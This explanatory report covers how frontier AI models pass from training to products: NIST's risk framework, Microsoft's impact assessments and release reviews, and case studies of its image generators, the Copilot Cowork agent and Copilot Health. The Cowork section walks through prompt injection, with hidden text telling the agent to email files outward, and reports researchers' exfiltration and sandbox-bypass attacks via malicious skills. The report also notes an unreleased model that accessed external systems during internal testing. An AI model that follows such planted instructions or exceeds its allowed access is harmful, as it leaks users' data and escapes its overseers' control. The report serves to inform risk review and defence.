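# How frontier AI models become products: internal reviews, impact assessments, mitigations and customer documentation

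## What happens between a trained model and a shipped product

A frontier AI model is a large neural network whose abilities are at or near the best of its time. Almost everyone who uses one does so through a product, offered by companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A product consists of the model, its interface, the tools and data the model can access, the filters around it and the terms of use. The developer is the company that builds a model or product. The deployer uses it in an organisation or offers it to others, and one company is often both.

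After training a model and before releasing it to customers, the developer's staff write down what the product is for, work out whom it could harm, test it, add safeguards, decide whether to release it, and prepare documents for its users. Companies have mostly designed these steps themselves, although laws now require some of the steps. The work happens in private, so outsiders mainly see the documents produced at the end.

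### One model, three products

The same model poses different risks when a developer offers it as a chatbot, a coding agent or a health assistant. A person reads the chatbot's text before anything happens, so most of the harm it can do comes through that reader, who may believe a false answer or get instructions that nobody should have. The coding agent runs commands and edits files, often with no one checking each step, so an error can wipe out data before anyone notices. It also reads web pages and code files written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in them that the model may follow as if they came from its user (prompt injection). The health assistant may be unable to take any actions, but its users are sometimes ill and tend to leave out information.

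In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks Copilot Health, its health assistant, about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. An answer that is correct about sore calves in general could miss the possibility of a blood clot, so the team had the product ask follow-up questions. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and arranges meetings inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account, must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Tests on the model alone would probably not have shown the need for either measure.

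### The usual steps

Developers name and order the steps differently, and they move back and forth between them. Most start with a description of the intended use, which covers who the product is for, what it should do, where it will run and which uses the developer does not support. The product team normally writes and signs this description, which often determines how much scrutiny the product gets. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and a tool then assigns the matching requirements. A team that understates what its product does could get a lighter review than the product needs, which may be why Microsoft has added quality checks at this point.

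The team then lists the possible harms in an impact assessment, a written analysis of who could be harmed, how, and what the developer will do about it. In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for the likelihood and size of each impact, with evidence from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and people outside the team. The product team usually drafts the assessment, and a central office reviews it if the use is high-stakes.

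The next step is to test the system for the listed risks. Some tests use software to score the model's answers to large sets of prompts. Others are red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Product teams run many of these tests themselves, but NIST wants independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, to take part. It also wants a written record of any risk that nobody could measure.

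The next step is mitigation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes the common methods: filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, running classifiers that block harmful requests or answers, and limiting who can use which capabilities. It acknowledges that these methods have weaknesses. For example, filtering out dangerous biology also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model trained to refuse may still comply when someone rephrases the request.

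Teams usually have to test a model again after adding mitigations. Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's testers ran the raw model, and it produced some harmful images. They switched on filters, tested again, added more detectors and tried a public benchmark. Then they found that the model sometimes included children when the prompt had only implied them, as in a scene of people on a trampoline, so they made the filter stricter. The stricter filter also blocked some harmless images, which the team accepted. This stage produces a set of safeguards, which are normally the engineers' responsibility, and a record of how well they work, which is normally the testers'.

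Some risk remains after any set of mitigations, and someone has to accept this residual risk, reduce it further or cancel the release. NIST wants executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of development and deployment. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group works from two documents described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers how strong the protections are. The group then judges the residual risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, so on this wording the group cannot stop a release by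 itself. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

In the release review, a company decides whether to release the product, who gets it and on what conditions. Executives in a large company cannot look closely at every launch. At Microsoft, assessment teams review the test results at each release checkpoint.

Customer documentation should be ready by then. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) that developers explain a model's appropriate uses and limitations, and how to reduce risk and build on the model safely. At Microsoft, policy, legal and engineering staff review model documentation together.

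After release, companies monitor the product, which produces logs, incident reports and sometimes a decision to limit or withdraw it. Partnership on AI distinguishes between restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending it while staff fix a problem, and retiring it permanently. NIST asks organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for switching off a system that does not behave as intended. Internal audits assess whether the whole process works, and researchers published a method for them in 2020.

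### NIST's four functions

Several companies, including Microsoft, organise this work by the four functions in NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*): govern, map, measure and manage.

Govern covers standing arrangements, such as policies, roles, training and an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. It applies at every stage, whereas an organisation can carry out the other functions separately for each system. In map, the organisation sets out the system's intended use and lists its possible harms. NIST expects it to know enough by the end of map to make an initial decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Measure covers testing, before deployment and regularly afterwards. In manage, staff rank the risks and choose whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. They document the remaining risks for buyers and users, and monitor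 the system in operation. Manage also includes another decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST says the functions are not a checklist and their order can vary, but it expects most organisations to start with map once they have governance in place.

In its framework, NIST asks organisations to keep residual risk within their risk tolerance, but lets them set that tolerance. A company could therefore follow every line of the framework and still release something that most outsiders would think reckless. NIST also names nobody below the executive level who should be able to block a launch. Microsoft has added a central review before release, alongside the framework's four functions.

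NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor for public comment, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. Its diagram shows the same four functions.

### Impact assessment and capability testing

An impact assessment is one of two rather different exercises that people call "risk assessment". It starts by identifying who will use the product, who else it will affect, and what could go wrong for them. Microsoft follows this approach in its rules for extra review of what it calls Sensitive Uses. Staff must refer a product if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Even a fairly weak model can qualify if a hospital uses it to decide which patients to treat first.

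Developers run capability tests under frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers typically begin by checking whether the model crosses a threshold, for example by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer applies mitigations, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The frameworks don't require these steps for a model that stays below the threshold.

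In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown vulnerabilities, even in well-defended systems, and work out how to exploit them without a person directing every stage. This finding does not depend on a particular user or victim, or on whether the model ends up in a chatbot or a coding agent. OpenAI's 2025 framework bars deployment at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and at Critical it also requires such safeguards during development.

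Capability tests and impact assessments catch different problems, so neither can replace the other. Tests for weapons or hacking would not catch the bad answer about calf pain, and a team assessing a health assistant might never think to check whether the model can break into a power grid. With capability tests, the developer can set the threshold before anyone sees the results, which leaves less room for argument close to launch. But the Forum's account of mitigations centres on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. An impact assessment can cover any risk, but it will miss those its writers don't think of. Microsoft does both, with a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the most dangerous capabilities.

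Some developers want to go further and write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described them as something to aspire to and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Forms of release

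The narrowest form of release is internal deployment, in which only the developer's own staff use the model. It used to attract little attention. Partnership on AI's checklist for in-house models covers evaluation and red teaming but, unlike its checklist for models that customers can access, has no section on monitoring after deployment.

That omission seems out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, the trade site eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

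A developer may then give selected partners access, often under an agreement that lets the developer monitor their use closely. A preview is usually open to more customers, who can try the product knowing that it is unfinished and may change. Microsoft distinguishes private previews, for chosen customers, from public ones. General availability means any eligible customer can get the finished product. Copilot Cowork went from an early-access programme in late March 2026 to general availability in June.

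In a staged release, the developer widens access to a model as evidence comes in. The aim is to learn about the model while it still has few users, which only works if someone reads the evidence and has the authority to stop the release.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download and run the model. A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, tighten a filter or cut someone off, but it can't do this for copies that other people run. The download also doesn't include the product's filters. Refusal training remains in the weights, but the Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens, can undo it. The developer therefore has to judge the residual risk once, before release, for products that other people will build.

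### Where model cards came from

The best-known document in this process, the model card, predates the current generation of products. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. Most of them worked at Google, and they presented the idea at a conference on fairness in January 2019. They complained that systematic errors were discovered only once a model was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with colleagues showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

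The proposed card has nine sections, from basic details of the model to caveats and recommendations. One section includes out-of-scope uses, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from the warning labels on food and toys. Another breaks the test results down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, so that readers can see bad results for some people even when the average is good. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might be unable to provide details of the training data, and they did not ask anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques.

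Model cards became widely used. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 of them and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

Mitchell and colleagues' sample cards covered a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, both of which have uses that are easy to state. Stating the intended use of a general-purpose model is much harder because it may be used as a chatbot, a coding agent or a health assistant. A card about the model alone also leaves out the filters and permissions that each product adds. Developers now also publish system cards, which describe a model together with its safeguards. Microsoft writes application cards for individual products too, and its 2026 report counted 20 application and platform cards, all published since January.

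## Microsoft's release reviews and impact assessments

Microsoft has published more about its internal process than any other large developer. Its publications include the blank form that its teams fill in and, since 2024, a yearly report. The process is based on a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019, published a revised one in 2022, added internal requirements for generative AI in 2023, and has now redesigned the whole Standard.

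### The 2022 Standard

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) has 17 goals under six headings: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Some goals, such as fitness for purpose, apply to every AI system. Others apply only to certain kinds. For example, a team must tell people they are dealing with AI if the system imitates a person or makes realistic images, audio or video.

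For many of the goals, the team decides how to measure success and sets what Microsoft calls Responsible Release Criteria, the results the product should reach before release. It then runs the tests and records what it finds. For the goal on quality of service, the team identifies which groups of people might get a worse product and sets the lowest acceptable performance for any group and the largest acceptable gap between groups.

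The team therefore sets its own criteria, and missing them doesn't automatically stop the release. If a product misses its criteria for human oversight, the team must consult the reviewers named in its impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap until it's fixed. If some groups get worse service than planned, the team must try to redesign the system and then tell customers about any disparity that remains. The rule on fitness for purpose is stricter. When the evidence doesn't support an intended use, the team must stop presenting the product as suitable for that use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

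Some flexibility is reasonable, since no team can make an AI product perfect. But it means a release depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement, and the Standard leaves each part of the company to choose its reviewers under its own compliance process.

The firmest checkpoint comes before development starts, when a team must complete an impact assessment and get all the required approvals. The team must then update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

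### The 2026 redesign

AI products now often combine several models with outside tools and data. Microsoft argues in its 2026 report that one-off assessments of single models work less well for these products. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new Standard, which has two chapters.

The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including systems made to order for one customer. The Deployer Chapter, which is new, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers through its websites and products. Before deploying such an application, a team studies the developer's documentation and assesses the risks of its planned use. The team then records the residual risk and its reasons for going ahead.

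In the Developer Chapter, Microsoft distinguishes between models, platform services on which customers build their own AI, and finished applications. Each of these three layers has core requirements that always apply. The first requirement is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether it has capabilities or uses that call for extra scrutiny. Scenario requirements also apply in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents and emotionally sensitive conversations.

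For example, a team whose chatbot remembers a user's earlier conversations and chats about their personal life would have to meet both the core requirements for applications and the Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires teams to discourage emotional entanglement, limit human-like behaviour and give young people extra protection. If the chatbot could also book appointments, the requirements for agents would presumably apply too. This structure lets Microsoft add rules for a new kind of product without rewriting the rest.

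Outsiders can't judge how demanding the new rules are, because the 2026 report describes their structure but doesn't give their text. It also omits the questions that determine a product's risk level, the rules for scoring the answers and the list of restricted uses. The requirements for frontier models are a partial exception, since they lead teams to the same expectations as the public Frontier Governance Framework. For most other products, the closest public text is the 2022 version, which may be quite different from the wording teams follow today.

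### Inside the impact assessment

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form with five sections. The company removed internal links, references and examples before publishing it. The table below illustrates the form with invented entries for a made-up product, a chat assistant on a large landlord's website that helps tenants report repairs.

| Part of the template | What the team records | Illustrative entry |
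|---|---|---|
| **1. System information** | | |
| Profile and release dates | Authors, reviewers and planned dates | Repairs assistant; testing in March, launch in June |
| Description, purpose and features | What the team is building and why | Tenants describe a fault; the assistant suggests a simple fix or books a repair |
| Places, languages and deployment | Where and how people will use it | UK; English now, Polish later; online service |
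| Intended uses | Who will use it, for what and where | Tenants at home reporting non-urgent faults |
| **2. Each intended use** | | |
| Fitness for purpose | How the system solves the problem | Quicker than the phone line; a trial will compare repair times |
| Stakeholders | Possible benefits and harms for each | Tenants: faster repairs, or a missed gas leak. Repair staff: fewer calls, or wrong job details |
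| Oversight | Who runs and controls the system | The landlord's repairs desk can take over any chat |
| Fairness | Groups that may need attention | Tenants who write little English may wait longer |
| Four multiple-choice ratings | Readiness of the technology, difficulty of the task, role of people, complexity of the setting | Similar systems exist; complex task; mostly automated, with hand-off to staff; unpredictable setting |
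| **3. Adverse impact** | | |
| Restricted and unsupported uses | Uses that policy limits, and uses to avoid | None restricted. Unsupported: emergencies; using chats as evidence for evictions |
| Limitations and failures | Where it will do badly, and who suffers | It can't see the fault, and may treat a smell of gas as routine |
| Misuse | How people could abuse it | Someone books false repairs at a neighbour's flat |
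| Sensitive Use triggers | Yes or no to three questions | Injury: yes. Access to housing services: yes. Human rights: no |
| **4. Data requirements** | Data needed, and whether existing data is suitable | Past repair reports; very few in Polish |
| **5. Summary of impact** | | |
| Harms and mitigations | First ideas for dealing with each harm | Any mention of gas brings up the emergency number and alerts staff |
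| Goals and sign-off | Which goals apply; reviewers' names and dates | Includes all five accountability goals; reviewers sign before development |

The form is good for identifying harms to people who never chose to use the product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. Patients on low incomes may have gone home early because they couldn't afford to stay. A system trained on those records could predict short stays for similar patients and make it harder for them to get a bed. In the example, the team plans to compare predictions across groups and redesign the system if it finds a disparity.

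The form has no column for how likely or how severe each harm is, although NIST asked for both a year later. A team could list a missed gas leak next to a badly timed appointment without ranking them. Teams first complete the form before development, so it initially contains planned mitigations but no evidence that they work. Reviewers confirm that the document benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise, but the sign-off table has no place for anyone to accept the residual risk.

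The form suits general-purpose technology less well. The guide tells teams to list one or a few example uses for a platform that customers could use in many settings. This keeps the work manageable but leaves most customer uses unexamined. Microsoft's new division into layers may help, because the team behind each application has its own requirements to meet.

### Restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses

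Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary international reporting scheme, defines three categories of risky uses.

A restricted use is one that Microsoft's own rules limit, usually by restricting how its staff may develop or deploy the technology. The company's Office of Responsible AI writes the list and updates it periodically. When the EU's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, the company added matching restricted uses, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft also surveyed engineering teams to find existing products that might be affected, and changed its contracts to bar customers from using its services for the banned practices. Some restricted uses may be allowed under conditions, since the 2022 Standard tells teams to follow the requirements for each use, but the Deployer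 Chapter says a deployment in a restricted category cannot go ahead.

A use is sensitive if it meets at least one of the three triggers, which cover life opportunities, injury and human rights. Microsoft allows sensitive uses, but the team must report them to the Office and go through an extra review.

An unsupported use is one that people might reasonably be expected to try, but that the team did not design or test the product for, or that it advises against. The guide's example is using software that reads handwriting to check whether a signature is genuine, when nobody has tested it for that. Microsoft mainly responds to such uses by warning customers in the documentation. Customers may be able to ignore the warning, so it protects the public much less than a restriction does.

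One use can fall into more than one category. In the hospital example, the team thinks of five uses. The intended uses are allocating beds and scheduling shifts. The unsupported uses are insurers refusing to pay for stays longer than predicted, and staff turning patients away because the system predicts a full ward. The fifth is misuse, where someone hacks the system to change nurses' shifts. Microsoft treats all five as sensitive and none as restricted. The triggers for review are therefore broad, and a team can't avoid review by labelling the worrying uses as unsupported.

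### How a case reaches the reviewers

A team building a generative AI product first answers a short factual questionnaire, which determines the product's requirements. The team then works through those requirements in an internal tool, which Microsoft launched in 2024 with a dashboard showing which requirements teams have completed. Before release, the team reviews its risk management with specialists from across the company, who can add recommendations and requirements.

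Microsoft's central AI Red Team, set up in 2018 and independent of the product teams, red-teams the products and models that the company classes as high-risk. Product teams generally red-team everything else themselves, and reviewers look at their results as part of a launch readiness assessment. A high-risk product that is wrongly given a lower risk level could therefore miss the central team's testing.

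If a product meets any of the three triggers, the team reports it to the Office of Responsible AI, preferably early in the design. Staff in the Office's Sensitive Uses programme work with the product's engineers and can set extra requirements. The made-up repairs assistant would need this review because it could mishandle a gas leak. The Office might require a person to read every message that mentions gas or electricity. Sensitive Use review covers all kinds of AI, so it can apply to an older system that predicts hospital stays as well as to a chatbot.

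In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to give teams early guidance on features that no rules cover yet, such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer. Microsoft can later turn this guidance into core or scenario requirements.

### Who can stop a release

The Office of Responsible AI writes policy, advises teams and runs the Sensitive Use process. The Responsible AI Council sits above it and meets every quarter, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The Council's members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Microsoft said in 2025 that each member is accountable for whether their own group follows the rules. Below them, division leads and a network of "champions" help product teams with the daily work. The board of directors' Environmental, Social, and Public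 Policy Committee receives regular reports on the programme's progress.

The 2026 report does not name any person or body that can stop a team from releasing a finished product. Reviewers and the Office each have part of that power. Under the 2022 Standard, reviewers can withhold approval before development begins. The Office can put a use on the restricted list or set requirements for a sensitive product that the team may be unable to meet. For frontier models, Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but the filing does not specify who makes that finding.

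Product teams sometimes block their own releases. Microsoft reports that the team behind Ask Microsoft, a customer service agent on its websites, runs automated safety checks and halts deployment if the agent fails them. This safeguard is useful, but it relies on the same team that wants to launch the agent.

In practice, a serious dispute probably goes up to the corporate vice president in charge of the product, who would then be accountable both for following the rules and for a part of the business that may want the launch. The Council could overrule a vice president, but it meets only four times a year, and at the current rate about 600 generative AI cases arrive between meetings. The board committee is even further from individual launches. Microsoft may well have a clear internal rule for these disputes. If it does, publishing it would answer outsiders' most important question about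 the process.

### What the review figures can show

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review, up from just over 1,300 in 2024. The Sensitive Uses programme received more than 450 cases in that July-to-June period, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019.

Microsoft says more than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for individual customers. Of the custom systems, about 21% were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% for financial services. On one summary page, the report gives the 30% figure for agents as a share of the 2,500 generative AI reviews instead. The two shares may be similar, or one may be a mistake.

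In many of the cases Microsoft saw in 2024, teams were updating an existing application rather than launching a new product, either by switching to a newer model or by adding languages, images or audio. The 2026 report describes the same 2,500 items as cases submitted for guidance in one place and as releases the company assessed in another. Cases and releases could differ if some teams submitted a product and never launched it.

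The 2026 report does not give the number of products that the reviewers refused, delayed or changed. In its account of generative AI reviews, the 2025 report also gives the number of submissions but not their outcomes.

The volumes show that Microsoft runs reviews on a large scale, that the workload has grown quickly and that agents now account for a good part of the high-risk reviews. They give almost no indication of how strict the reviews are, since Microsoft would report the same figure of 2,500 whether its reviewers had approved everything or rejected half. The growth is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more AI products, wider coverage or smaller changes being sent for review. Without staffing figures, we also can't tell whether each case now gets more attention or less.

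The case studies are better evidence that reviews change products. For instance, the team behind the image generator tightened its filters after testing. But Microsoft chose the cases, and every product it describes in detail was released. A product that reviewers turned down would be a more informative example than another they approved.

A low number of refusals would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that reviewers are lenient or that teams drop bad ideas early, expecting to be refused. It would be more useful to know how many products left review with new requirements, how long the delays were, and how often reviewed products later caused harm. Microsoft could publish these figures without naming any product.

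In early 2025, an independent certifier found that Microsoft 365 Copilot met ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This is evidence that Microsoft has a working management system for that product, but customers can't tell from it how often the system leads to a rejection.

### Reports of problems after release

Incident figures could in principle show whether the reviews work. In 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws, received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. According to Microsoft, information disclosure made up 21.3% of the cases and harm caused by AI output 13%. In about 40% of the cases, staff either found no vulnerability or safety harm or could not reproduce the reported problem. Microsoft warns that the data is noisy and shows only rough proportions.

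These numbers cover a different twelve months from the review figures, and Microsoft does not say which of the affected products went through a Sensitive Use review. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether reviewed products cause fewer problems or whether the extra review makes a difference.

The reports probably also miss many of the harms that impact assessments are meant to prevent. Security researchers are the people most likely to report to a security centre, while a tenant who got bad advice about a gas leak would be more likely to call the landlord. Microsoft found that every AI incident it handled in 2024 involved malicious use rather than a malfunction or ordinary use. That could reflect who reports incidents, though it might also mean that the reviews had dealt with the ordinary failures.

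Microsoft's product teams went over their risk management for Microsoft 365 Copilot with the company's specialists before every release cycle, but at least one flaw got past these reviews. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the Microsoft 365 audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries from a separate system, found no evidence that anyone had harmed customers this way, and fixed the logging.

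## Three Microsoft products taken through review

Microsoft's review figures show how many products go through its process, but not what happens to any of them. Outsiders mostly have to learn that from the release case studies in the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The report covers two image generators, the office agent Copilot Cowork and the health assistant Copilot Health. *Principles and approach*, a page on Microsoft's website, lists four more cases, including a small model that operates a computer and a feature that browses the web.

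Microsoft says the cases illustrate how its risk management and pre-release reviews work in practice. It also describes sharing information as a "stabilizing signal" for regulators, customers and users while AI laws are changing quickly. Microsoft has a commercial reason as well. In 2025 it wrote that its customers were eager to learn how it had scaled up its own programme and had found trustworthy AI to be good for business. A company deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its email will want some evidence of careful testing, and a case study is easier to read than a policy.

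These purposes probably explain the format. Each case follows NIST's map, measure and manage functions, moving from a risk to a safeguard and ending with the product's release. Other companies can learn a method from this, but the format has no natural place for a safeguard that didn't work or a reviewer who objected.

### MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2

Microsoft launched two models that turn written descriptions into pictures, MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026. The developers chose explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. They did not list fake pictures of real people, although Microsoft names deepfakes elsewhere in the report as a growing form of misuse. The company may have dealt with that risk separately, since it also describes work on watermarks and records of where an image came from.

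The developers first removed explicit violence and images of child sexual exploitation from the training data. A model trained on few such images should be worse at producing them. Filtering can't prevent all harmful images, though, because image models can combine things they learned from separate, harmless pictures.

Testers then ran MAI-Image-1 without filters, using hostile prompts that included jailbreaks, which are worded to get round a model's safety training. Microsoft says only that this produced a limited set of harmful images. The test provides a baseline for measuring how much protection the filters add.

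The filters check both the user's prompt and the finished picture, and another component rewrites each prompt before it reaches the image generator. Microsoft describes the filters as having "strong baseline performance", with some edge cases remaining. The team then tried its own hostile prompts and found a few images, mostly mild or ambiguous, that led it to add detectors. Microsoft describes the images that still got through on a later public benchmark as highly ambiguous.

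The last change was the stricter filter for pictures of children. Suppose a filter scores each image from 0 to 100 for the chance that it shows a child in a worrying situation. In an invented test of 1,000 images, 10 of which show this, blocking everything above 80 might stop 6 of the 10, along with 5 harmless pictures. Blocking everything above 50 might stop 9 of the 10, but also 60 harmless pictures. Microsoft made its threshold stricter because mistakes about children are so serious. This seems like the right choice, and it is the clearest trade-off in the three cases. But without the error rates, outsiders can't tell how much safety the change added or how many more harmless pictures it blocked.

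MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters. Reviewers examined more than 2,000 images the model had produced in private benchmarking and judged a "very small number" potentially harmful. Microsoft's example is an image of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Such images appeared only occasionally in further tests, and the team attributed them to random variation. Microsoft says its filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and the team rated the model's risk as low.

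Two thousand images are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful images, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 670, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a service making a million images a day would produce about 1,500 harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that the 2,000 images resemble what real users ask for. Microsoft doesn't say whether the prompts were ordinary or hostile, and a handful of harmful images would be much more worrying if the prompts were ordinary. The claim that every attempt to produce sexualised content was blocked is also hard to judge without the number of attempts, because blocking 10,000 determined attempts is much stronger evidence than blocking 20.

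After giving MAI-Image-2 its low rating, the team ran central evaluations before offering the model on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. Because of the results, it added more classifiers and filtered pictures of children more strictly. The central evaluations had apparently found problems that the earlier tests had missed or that the developers had left for the platform to handle. This is fairly good evidence that a company should test a model again in each product.

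In October 2026, the web page for Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* listed a newer version, MAI-Image-2.6, which accepts photographs as well as text. Users could upload photographs of people they know and ask for altered versions, so the tests in the case study would not be enough for this version.

### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork can send email, arrange meetings, search a user's files and write documents. These abilities qualified it for Sensitive Use review. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified three groups of risks: attacks that manipulate the agent, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work.

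Prompt injection is probably the most worrying of these attacks for an agent that can send email. Its victim is the user, who in an ordinary jailbreak is the one trying to get round the rules. Suppose a manager asks Cowork to summarise the week's messages from suppliers. One message contains an instruction, in tiny white text, for AI assistants to find the latest price list and email it to an outside address. The manager never sees this text, but Cowork reads it. The model receives the manager's request and the supplier's message as one stretch of text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are just material to read. If it follows the hidden instruction, it will try to send the price list from the manager's own account.

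Microsoft uses classifiers to detect text that resembles an attack. A technique called spotlighting helps the model distinguish outside content from trusted instructions. Cowork also warns the user about suspected attacks. If these defences fail, permissions and approvals should limit the damage.

Cowork has the same permissions as its user. Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* says, "If you can't see a file, neither can Cowork." This stops a junior employee from using the agent to read the payroll. It gives much less protection against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still reach everything its user can, which for a manager may be thousands of files.

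Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, which explains the product to customers, describes approval as the primary safety mechanism. The user sees a preview before approving an action, so the manager in the example could spot an email to an unfamiliar address and cancel it.

Users can also get around this step without giving permission in their original instructions. According to Microsoft's user guide, they can select "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation, or approve several waiting actions at once. They can schedule tasks for times when they may not be watching, and some background operations run without showing each step. These exceptions make the product usable, since few people would want an assistant that asks about every calendar entry. But if the manager had told Cowork to stop asking about email, it could have sent the price list without another prompt.

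Microsoft says Cowork will refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. These refusals guard against misuse by the customer rather than by an outside attacker. Microsoft doesn't report how reliably Cowork refuses when a manager rewords the request, for instance by asking whose emails suggest the lightest workload.

The product team tested Cowork against all the risks the reviewers had identified. Microsoft says only that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" while maintaining performance. It's unclear whether this means higher than an earlier version, the model without safeguards or another product. The application card lists nine kinds of safety test, including attempts to make Cowork act without approval, but gives no scores.

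Microsoft was much more precise about price. At launch, it claimed that Cowork cost on average 30–40% less per prompt than Anthropic's rival product, Claude Cowork. A footnote in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) describes the 125 test runs on 12 prompts, the model both products used, and how staff calculated the costs. A similar footnote about prompt injection would have been more useful to a customer worried about security.

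Cowork was in early access from 30 March 2026 until its general release on 16 June. Microsoft says this phased release limited exposure while the team looked for real-world problems and checked that the safeguards worked. Even so, more than half of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork by the June launch, though possibly with only a few employees in each company. In the general release, Cowork was off until an administrator switched it on. Data Loss Prevention, which companies use to stop sensitive information from leaving, was still "coming soon", so some customers may have preferred to wait.

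During the preview, outside researchers at the security company PromptArmor found a serious problem. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork did not ask for approval before sending an email or Teams message to its own user. The researchers hid instructions in a skill, a file that describes how to do a task and that people often find online. Cowork then sent its user a message that, once opened, gave the attacker access to the user's files. Willison (2026) drew attention to the finding under the same title on 26 May and called preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents.

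The attack worked in all five trials. That is a small sample, but an attack with a 50% success rate would work five times in a row only about 3% of the time. PromptArmor designed the attack and sells monitoring of AI products, so its result can't be used to estimate how often Cowork resists attacks in general. But the result shows a gap in the approval step that customers could not have learned about from Microsoft's guidance. During the preview, Microsoft told them that Cowork would not carry out sensitive actions without their explicit consent.

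Microsoft did not mention this finding in its launch announcement three weeks later or in the case study, so it's unclear whether the company closed the gap before general release. Eight days after that release, PromptArmor reported a separate flaw that let malicious code in a skill send out a user's data. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* says Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with the problem. PromptArmor did not report any use of either attack against a real customer.

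Microsoft published the case study on 1 September. In it, the company says the phased release let the team identify real-world issues, but doesn't describe any.

### Copilot Health

Copilot Health is a separate part of Copilot where people can ask about their health and connect their medical records and data from wearable devices. It also went through Sensitive Use review, where the team worked with the Office of Responsible AI and identified two main harms. An answer might rely on unreliable sources, or it might be wrong for a particular person, such as a user with calf pain after a long flight, because Copilot didn't know enough about them.

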